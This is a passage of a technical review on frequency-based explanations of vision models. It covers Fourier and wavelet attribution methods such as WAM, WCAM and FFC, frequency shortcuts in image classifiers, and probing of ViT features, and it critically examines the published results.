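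*Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (Yun, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference between attention and convolution to how many patches each patch exchanges information with. In 240 simulations, convolutions with small kernels let through more high-frequency variation, while those with large kernels behaved much like attention. The simulations used random weights, so they describe the architectures, not trained models.

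Some smoothing does seem to reduce accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues split each attention matrix into a uniform part, which only averages the tokens, and a remainder, which they multiply by a learned factor. In the two-token example, a factor of 5 turns the matrix into one that leaves both tokens unchanged. This rescaling and a related technique raised accuracy by up to 1.1% for DeiT and 0.5% for Swin.

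These results all concern frequency across the token grid, so they don't show that a ViT loses fine texture from the image. The stripes with 56 cycles per image give every patch the same token, and averaging identical tokens leaves them unchanged, so information about the stripes can pass through any number of attention steps.

### Frequency inside vision-language models

The same distinction matters in *HAFI-VLM* (Cui, Su and colleagues, 2026). The paper arranged the tokens of three large ViTs (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained with labels) on their grid and measured how much of the variation across the grid was slow, medium or fast in each layer. Each model had its own typical profile, which hardly changed between six sets of images with very different frequency content, or after fine-tuning on questions about text in images.

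Cui, Su and colleagues conclude that these models can't adapt the detail they extract to the question. A standard image encoder does produce the same tokens whatever the question is. But two images can have the same profile across the grid and very different token contents, so a fixed profile doesn't show that fine detail inside the patches is missing.

Their remedy provides more direct evidence. They gave the encoder extra tokens made from the image's DCT coefficients and weighted each frequency band according to the question. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text rose to 68.5%, from 64.3% for the same model fine-tuned in the same way without the additions. The stronger Qwen2.5-VL improved only from 85.2% to 86.2%. The original tokens seem to lack some usable detail, especially in the older model, although the added modules may also help for other reasons.

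*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) filtered out only the highest spatial frequencies, the fastest variation across the grid of image tokens, inside the language model. Performance fell most on reading text and charts, and less on general knowledge and other visual tasks, so how much a model relies on fine variation depends on the task.

### Reading the image's frequencies from the model

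Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested whether the frequencies of the input image can be read from a model's internal vectors. They converted 10,000 ImageNet photographs to greyscale, divided the frequencies into 12 bands and computed each band's share of each photograph's total energy (the squared strength of the waves). They fitted a linear formula on 80% of the photographs to predict each share from the model's vector, and tested it on the rest. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true shares, averaged over the bands.

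| Model | After patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Frequency content is easiest to read in the middle of the network for every band, including the highest. A second set of photographs gave the same pattern. This suggests that attention does not simply erase fine detail layer by layer, since we would then expect frequency content to become steadily harder to read from the start.

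The low correlations after the patch embedding may come from averaging and not from any loss in the tokens. Kitessa and Zhao suggest that the patch embedding acts as a low-pass filter, because a single patch covers so little of the image. But they averaged the tokens of all patches before fitting the formula. The patch embedding is linear, so the average token describes only the average patch. If one patch has bright stripes where another has dark ones, the stripes cancel out in the average, even though both tokens contain them.

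At the output step, CLIP projects its final vector to the same number of dimensions as its text vectors, which barely changes the correlations. The results match those from random projections of the same size, so CLIP's learned projection doesn't seem to preserve some frequencies better than others. In DINOv2, the class token gives lower correlations than the average of the patch tokens, and the gap is largest at low to middle frequencies. Kitessa and Zhao attribute this loss to how the class token gathers information. It could matter for explanations, because a classifier that reads only the class token has less direct access to the frequencies than one that reads the patch tokens.

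A high correlation doesn't mean that the model uses the information, and Kitessa and Zhao acknowledge that their study is observational. A vector that only identifies the scene could also produce a fairly high correlation, since photographs of clear sky contain little fine detail and photographs of grass contain a lot. The study also leaves out colour and the direction of patterns, and its linear formula misses anything the model stores in a more complicated form.

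### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a model to recognise a class. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio search for such sets in the Fourier transform of ImageNet photographs:

1. Divide the range of frequencies into large blocks and choose 60% of them at random, many times over.
2. Remove all other frequencies from a sample of training images and measure the model's loss for each class.
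3. Keep the sets with the lowest loss, divide them into smaller blocks and repeat.

Six rounds leave about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). If the model still recognises most images of a class from that class's remaining frequencies, those frequencies count as a shortcut. The search takes about 9 days for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

The clearest case is "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete images but 94% of the filtered ones, and ViT-B behaved similarly. A fine mesh is a regular pattern, so a few frequencies are plausibly enough to identify it. A heat map would presumably highlight the screen, which would look like a perfect explanation but wouldn't show that the window around it was unnecessary.

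Searching for sets of frequencies also finds more than testing them one at a time. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-18 recognised 90% of oxen from the frequencies that the new search selected, compared with 2% from those that the earlier one-at-a-time method selected. Frequencies can be redundant with one another, like a cow's two ears, so removing only one may change little.

However, the filtered images are unnatural, and the test counts only correct answers. If the filter makes every photograph look like a mesh, the model may call all of them "window screen", and a score of 94% would partly reflect that bias. This is the frequency version of missingness bias. The result shows that these frequencies are sufficient for the prediction, but not that the model relies on them when it sees the complete image.

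Shortcuts aren't always harmful. Classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than others on new photographs and on photographs damaged by noise, blur or weather effects. They did worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which preserve the object's shape but not its usual texture. A user therefore needs to know which frequencies a model depends on and whether the images it will be used on contain them.

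Low frequencies can also serve as shortcuts. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which fine texture should matter most, such as recognising fabrics, types of ground and diseased tissue. They removed one frequency band at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. Models trained on ordinary images relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which the researchers attribute to shading, camera effects and other features of the background.

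They then trained new models on images without those frequencies. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies. Most of the detailed results are for ResNet-50, but two small ViTs led to similar conclusions. Retraining shows that the higher frequencies contain better evidence, which the original models made little use of when tested.

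Such a shortcut is particularly hard to find with a map of places, because uneven lighting covers the whole image. Dropping one patch leaves the rest of the lighting visible, and the heat map may be faint everywhere or bright on whatever fabric fills the frame.

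## Attribution and ablation with Fourier and wavelet components

An attribution method can score any set of numbers that fully describes the image, not only its pixels. The choice of numbers can change the explanation, even for an image of two pixels. Suppose a model computes f = x₁ − x₂ and the pixels are 3 and 1, so the output is 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 3 to the first pixel and −1 to the second. The Haar transform describes the same image by a sum, 3 + 1 = 4, and a difference, 3 − 1 = 2. The output equals the difference, so integrated gradients now attributes 0 to the sum and 2 to the difference.

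Both results add up to the score, but the second is more useful here because it shows that the model ignores overall brightness. If we brighten both pixels by 10, the score stays at 2. The pixels then get 13 and −11, while the sum and the difference still get 0 and 2. For the model f = x₁, which uses only the first pixel, pixels are the better choice because they get 3 and 0, whereas the sum gets 2 and the difference 1. The problem is that the best components depend on how the model works, which is what we are trying to find out.

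### Splitting a patch's score by scale

The wavelet transform is linear, so the straight path from the baseline to the image is the same in pixels and wavelets. Integrated gradients averages the same gradients along that path, so switching to wavelets adds no new information about the model. A pixel map multiplies each pixel by its average gradient, while a wavelet map first combines those gradients into one for each wavelet, then multiplies it by the wavelet's coefficient.

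This regrouping suits a ViT with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Haar patterns 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels wide fit exactly inside a patch, so four levels of the transform turn the patch's 768 numbers into 768 coefficients. The coefficients' attributions add up to the same total as the pixels' attributions, so the wavelet map splits the patch's score by scale without changing it.

In the earlier example of the striped patch, the patch gets 6 points under both the brightness model and the stripe model. Attribution to Haar coefficients assigns all 6 points to the patch's average for the brightness model, and to details at the scale of 2 to 4 pixels for the stripe model. Unlike the patch scores, this shows that the stripe model would fail with a blurry camera.

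### Masks over wavelet coefficients

The first wavelet explanations used masks. CartoonX and its successor ShearletX adapted a method called meaningful perturbation, which learns which parts of an image to hide. *One Wave To Explain Them All* describes a version for wavelets. It gives every wavelet coefficient a mask value between 0 and 1, multiplies the two and rebuilds the image. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to make this quantity as large as possible:

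class score − α × sum of the mask values

A larger α removes more coefficients. (The printed formula minimises the class score plus the size of the mask. That would reward removing the evidence, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

The researchers could zero up to 90% of the coefficients while keeping a ResNet's class score about the same or higher. As α increased, the background disappeared first, then the colours and finally the object's shape. They conclude that the network relies on texture. However, a small share of a photograph's wavelet coefficients contains most of its energy, which is why wavelets are useful for compressing images. Any classifier, or a person, could probably do without many of the removed coefficients.

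Kasmi and colleagues use random masks in their Wavelet Scale Attribution Method (WCAM):

1. Compute the wavelet transform of the image and lay a grid of 28 by 28 cells over the coefficients.
2. Draw masks with one value per cell and multiply the coefficients by them.
3. Rebuild an image from each masked transform and run the model on it.
4. Estimate each cell's total Sobol index from the scores.

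The total Sobol index of a cell is the share of the variation in the score that involves that cell, alone or in combination with others. Suppose we keep or remove each of the cow's two ears at random, and the score is 1 if at least one is visible. The score's variance is 3/16. With the other ear fixed, one ear still causes a variance of 1/8 on average, so each ear has an index of (1/8)/(3/16) = 2/3. Occlusion would misleadingly give each ear zero, because removing one leaves the other visible. However, the index is also 2/3 if the score is 1 only when both ears are visible, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. It is also never negative, so it can't show that a cell is evidence against a class.

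With the recommended settings, WCAM needs 8 × (784 + 2) = 6,288 model runs per image. Kasmi and colleagues tested it on four convolutional networks and 100 images. Its faithfulness correlation ranged from 0.105 to 0.197 and was the best of all methods on three of the networks. When they summed the scales to get an ordinary spatial map, the correlation fell to between −0.037 and 0.020.

They attribute WCAM's advantage to the information about scale. This is probably right, but the advantage may reveal little about the particular model. Hiding a cell of coarse coefficients damages a large area of the image, so a map that always marked the coarse scales might also do well.

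### The Wavelet Attribution Method

The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) uses gradients instead of thousands of masks. *One Wave To Explain Them All* presents two variants, one that applies SmoothGrad to the wavelet coefficients and one that applies integrated gradients to them. It recommends the SmoothGrad variant for finding important details within a scale and the integrated gradients variant for comparing scales.

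They prove that the integrated variant is complete, but only for smooth wavelets, which would exclude Haar. The restriction is unnecessary because the rebuilt image changes smoothly as we change a coefficient, even though the Haar wavelet itself jumps from one position to the next. The two-pixel example uses Haar, and its values add up correctly.

The table shows results for DeiT-Tiny, a small ViT, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

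| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0.194 | 0.156 | 0.195 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.230 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.241 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.352 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| WAM, SmoothGrad variant | 0.546 | 0.123 | 0.216 |
| WAM, integrated variant | 0.492 | 0.072 | 0.182 |

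On three convolutional networks, the SmoothGrad variant again had the best insertion score and the integrated variant the best deletion score. On EfficientNet, for example, the SmoothGrad variant scored 0.447 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, the integrated variant scored 0.419 and 0.049, and Grad-CAM scored 0.364 and 0.303. WAM has no advantage on faithfulness correlation.

WAM's high insertion scores are hard to compare with those of older methods because the test adds wavelet coefficients for WAM and pixels for the others. Ordinary integrated gradients and WAM's integrated variant average the same gradients if they start from the same baseline, yet they score 0.095 and 0.492, so the difference must come mainly from inserting wavelets instead of pixels. The highest-ranked pixels are likely to appear as scattered dots on a blank image, while a few strong wavelets already form a blurry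 but recognisable picture. Comparing WAM with a ranking of wavelet coefficients by size alone would show how much of its score depends on information from the model, but the published tables don't include such a ranking.

Noise in a ViT's pixel gradients also affects WAM, because the gradient for each wavelet coefficient is a weighted sum of pixel gradients. The grid pattern described earlier can therefore appear as importance at particular scales. Multiplying the gradients by the coefficients may reduce this effect, because fine details usually have small coefficients.

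The randomization test gave reasonable results, but only for ResNet-18. The researchers reset more and more of its layers and compared the new maps with the originals over 1,000 images. The correlation fell for both variants, though less for the integrated one. They explain that even an untrained network tends to favour coarse scales. Another likely cause is that the integrated variant multiplies by the image's coefficients, which stay the same when the layers are reset. Integrated gradients had the same problem with the outline of a bird.

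Better evidence comes from comparing models whose reliance on different frequencies is known from other experiments. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks rely more on low frequencies than ordinary networks do. Both WCAM and WAM assigned more importance to coarse scales in these networks than in ordinary ones, and neither method required filtering the test images.

Information about scale helped explain why a model recognised a rooftop solar panel in one aerial photograph but missed the same panel in a second, less noisy one. A pixel map did not explain the difference. WAM showed that the model had relied on details 1 to 2 pixels wide in the first image, which were missing from the second. Each pixel covered 20 cm of ground, so the details were 20 to 40 cm across, and the researchers attribute them to background noise. Filtering these details out of the first image and running the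 model again would test whether it relied on them.

### Fast Fourier Correlation

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, introduced Fast Fourier Correlation (FFC), which scores the waves in an image:

1. Keep the model's weights fixed and change the image by gradient descent to lower the loss. The standard setting is five steps with a learning rate of 1,000.
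2. Compute the Fourier transforms of the original image (F) and the changed image (F′).
3. Give each coefficient the score

score = 2 Re(F × F̄′) / |F| − |F|

where F̄′ is the complex conjugate of F′ and Re takes the real part.

4. Rank the coefficients by their scores.

Gradient descent is meant to preserve or strengthen the waves that support the prediction and alter the rest. The fraction Re(F × F̄′) / |F| is the strength of the part of the changed wave that is in phase with the original.

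FFC favours strong waves whether or not the model uses them. A wave that grows from a strength of 2 to 5 without changing phase scores 2 × 5 − 2 = 8, while an unchanged wave with a strength of 10 scores 2 × 10 − 10 = 10. Liu and colleagues subtract |F| to reduce the influence of a wave's original strength, but because of the factor of 2, an unchanged wave still scores its own strength. Without that factor, the two waves would score 3 and 0.

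Their best-known result is that ViT-B/32 keeps its prediction on 80% of ImageNet photographs with 4% of the Fourier coefficients, or about 6,000 of the 150,528 in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. ResNet-50 needed 15%. *Fourier Feature Attribution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different score and reported 8% for ViT-B/32.

FFC also did much better than pixel methods in deletion tests, but these tests removed waves for FFC and the same number of pixels for the other methods. Since a few waves carry most of an image's energy, removing the top 10% of waves is not comparable to removing 10% of pixels. Liu and colleagues ran fairer tests that removed waves in the order given by other rankings. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, scored by the difference between the areas under the curves for removing the most and the least important features first. Higher scores are better.

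| Ranking | Removes | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFC | Waves | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Energy alone | Waves | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Frequency alone | Waves | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| Grad-CAM, converted to Fourier scores | Waves | 3.23 | 3.35 |
| Grad-CAM | Pixels | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | 2.62 | 1.95 |

Ranking waves by energy alone, without using the model, gets 96% of FFC's score on ResNet-18 and 93% on VGG16, so energy appears to explain most of FFC's results. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy can't explain them, because FFC still scores higher, including on ImageNet. The 4% result may also be largely due to the structure of photographs, because the strongest 4% of waves probably preserve a recognisable picture.

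In another test, they took misclassified images and removed up to 0.1% of the coefficients, starting with the highest-ranked. Ranking by FFC corrected 25% to 28% of the errors, compared with 3% for random removal, but it was not significantly better than ranking by energy. Adding noise to an image barely changes FFC's scores. Its sensitivity on ViT-B/32 was 0.085, compared with 0.908 for integrated gradients. We might expect this because FFC depends heavily on the image's own energy.

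Liu and colleagues planted a different signal in each class of an artificial dataset, added noise and trained a small network. FFC found the right signal more than 90% of the time, even with strong noise. This is limited evidence for FFC, because the planted signal in such data is often the strongest wave, and ranking waves by energy might also find it.

Fourier scores can still suggest useful hypotheses. ViT-B/32 mistook a kite (the bird) for a bustard, and removing the 15 highest-ranked coefficients corrected the error. Those coefficients, turned back into an image, showed a yellow background. In ImageNet, bustards often appear on yellow backgrounds, while kites mostly appear against blue sky. The model may have used the background colour, but this is one selected example, and Liu and colleagues did not systematically study how the removed coefficients relate to the causes of errors.

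### Is a wave easier to remove than a pixel?

Liu and colleagues argue that ablation is valid only for frequencies. They reason that setting a wave's amplitude to zero removes it, but no pixel value means "absent", because even a black or grey pixel has a colour. *Fourier Feature Attribution* adds that setting a pixel to zero removes nothing, because it amounts to adding a pulse that cancels the pixel.

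This distinction has no mathematical basis. An image can be written as a sum of waves or as a sum of single-pixel images, and in both cases the terms are orthogonal. Setting a coefficient to zero therefore removes one term and leaves the others unchanged. Removing a term is equivalent to adding its opposite, whether the term is a pixel or a wave.

Removing a wave can also add something new to the image. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 8, 0, 0, 0 has four Fourier coefficients, all equal to 8. If we set the coefficient of the fastest wave to zero, the row becomes 6, 2, −2, 2. The dark pixels now contain a ripple, and one of them has a negative brightness, which no camera would record.

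A more reasonable version of the argument is that, for most waves, zero strength is a more natural kind of absence than any one colour. It means that the image does not vary at that frequency. The exception is the zero frequency, which represents the average brightness, so zero is as arbitrary there as it is for a pixel.

An explanation depends on how the model reacts, and a filtered image may be as unfamiliar to it as one with black squares. Kitessa and Zhao note that the energy in natural images falls off in a regular way as frequency increases. A photograph with thousands of gaps in its spectrum breaks this pattern. Removing waves could therefore cause missingness bias too, and we can test for it in the same way, by removing random waves and checking whether the predictions drift towards a few classes.

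One of FFC's results may reflect such a bias. When Liu and colleagues removed low-ranked waves, the model's confidence in its original class rose, which they take as proof that those waves were confusing the network. But confidence in some other classes also rose, which suggests that filtering changes the model's outputs more generally.

### Using frequency to make a pixel map

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, use frequencies only as an intermediate step. Their method, FAMPE, extends AttEXplore, which moves an image step by step towards a different classification and credits each pixel with its gradient along the way. AttEXplore adds noise to all frequencies alike, while FAMPE treats low and high frequencies separately:

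1. Find the frequency below which 90% of the image's energy lies (ignoring average brightness), and split the spectrum there.
2. Multiply the low frequencies by random noise and a weight α. Multiply the high frequencies by different noise and 1 − α.
3. Turn the result back into an image and compute the gradient of the loss. Average this over 20 noisy copies.
4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and add the step times the average gradient to that pixel's score.
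5. Repeat for 10 steps.

The researchers tested FAMPE on 1,000 images per model, with α set either per model or per image. The pointing game here uses bounding boxes, and a random map scores about 0.5.

| Method | Insertion, ViT-B/16 | Insertion, MaxViT-T | Pointing game, ViT-B/16 | Pointing game, MaxViT-T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttEXplore | 0.477 | 0.383 | 0.657 | 0.644 |
| FAMPE, one α per model | 0.503 | 0.442 | 0.681 | 0.692 |
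| FAMPE, one α per image | 0.530 | 0.476 | 0.695 | 0.725 |

Without the frequency split, FAMPE's insertion and deletion scores were within 0.003 of AttEXplore's, so the gains come from weighting the frequencies. Choosing α for each image uses a shortened insertion test, so a better insertion score is unsurprising. Yavari and colleagues acknowledge this and use localization as an independent check. Localization improved on both transformers but got worse on Inception-v3, a convolutional network, where the pointing-game score fell from 0.894 to 0.871. They recommend one α per model as the default, partly because choosing it for each image takes almost three times as long.

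The best α was 0.8 for ViT-B/16, which favours low frequencies, and 0.1 for MaxViT-T, which favours high ones. The best value for an image hardly depended on how its energy was distributed across frequencies, so it seems to reflect the model more than the image. Yavari and colleagues suggest that α may indicate which frequencies are most informative about a model's decisions.

α changes the strength of the image as well as the noise, so the result doesn't establish this reading. With α = 0.8, the model receives about 80% of the low frequencies and 20% of the high ones. The result shows which filtered images produce the most useful gradients, and those gradients may be useful simply because they are less noisy. FAMPE's output is also an ordinary pixel map, so it doesn't show which frequencies mattered in a bright area.

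### Removing wavelets from a Vision Transformer

Few studies have removed wavelet components from a ViT's input to see what changes inside the model. Abraham and colleagues removed whole bands of wavelet coefficients from CIFAR-10 images and examined the effects on internal representations and attention. They found that fine details, particularly those captured by Haar wavelets, may affect how well an image can be reconstructed and how attention is distributed. They are cautious about these findings and call for more rigorous tests on larger and more varied datasets.

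One reason for caution is that CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so their finest details have at most 16 cycles per image. A photograph 224 pixels wide can contain up to 112 cycles, so 16 would be a fairly low frequency there. An effect of "high frequencies" on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about fine texture in ImageNet. The measurements also concern representations and attention, which can change without affecting the predicted class.

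In *Exploring Compositionality in Vision Transformers using Wavelet Representations*, Purushottamdas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked whether a ViT's response to an image is a combination of its responses to the image's wavelet parts. One level of the wavelet transform splits a photograph into four images that add up to the original: a coarse version and the horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. The researchers ran a ViT on each part separately.

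Adding the four sets of tokens did not reproduce the tokens of the complete image. This is expected, because each run also includes the position codes and the learned starting value of the class token. Even f(x) = x + 5 fails this test, since f(3) + f(1) = 14 but f(4) = 9.

They then looked for a weighted sum of the four class tokens that would make the classifier give the same output as for the complete image. They trained only these weights, not the ViT, on 30,000 of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The weighted sums were much more similar to the original class tokens than the plain sums were. Purushottamdas and colleagues conclude that the last layer approximately combines the parts from a one-level transform.

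If responses did combine in this way, we could measure the effect of each wavelet band separately and add up the results. However, a sum that gave the coarse part nearly all the weight could also score well, because the coarse part is a slightly blurred copy of the photograph, and a ViT usually classifies such a copy correctly. The result therefore supports compositionality only to the extent that the four parts together do better than the coarse part alone.

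### What the new components lose

A Fourier score has no location, because each wave covers the whole image. If a frequency of 56 cycles per image scores high in a photo of a cow, the evidence could be the cow's coat or a wire fence behind it, so a user can't tell from the score whether the model relies on the background. Adding a heat map doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may mark both the cow and the fence without showing which of them the high-scoring frequency came from.

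Wavelets keep the location but describe frequency less precisely than Fourier components, and their meaning depends on the type of wavelet. According to the WAM paper, Haar wavelets emphasise sudden changes and edges, Daubechies wavelets emphasise smooth patterns and fine texture, and biorthogonal wavelets emphasise curves and contours. The same model can therefore seem to use edges or texture in a map, depending on which wavelet the analyst chooses.

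They argue that the importance of a given scale at a given place does not depend on the choice of wavelet, and report that insertion and deletion scores for images agreed to eight decimal places across Haar, Daubechies and biorthogonal wavelets. Such close agreement is surprising because the tests use incomplete images. All three wavelets rebuild the same complete image, but removing a Haar coefficient changes it differently from removing a Daubechies coefficient. The agreement could mean that the wavelet setting had no effect in the test, so it is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter.

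The wavelet scale of an attribution can also change when the image shifts. The columns of the striped patch repeat the values 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2, and the stripe model's 6 points belong to the scale of 2 to 4 pixels. If we move both the stripes and the model's detector by one pixel, the columns repeat 0.2, 1, 1, 0.2. Each Haar pair now contains one dark and one bright column, so all 6 points move to the scale of 1 to 2 pixels, although the width of the stripes hasn't changed. Averaging the maps over several small shifts would reduce this effect but would take more runs. In the Fourier transform, stripes that cover the whole image stay at 56 cycles per image wherever they start.
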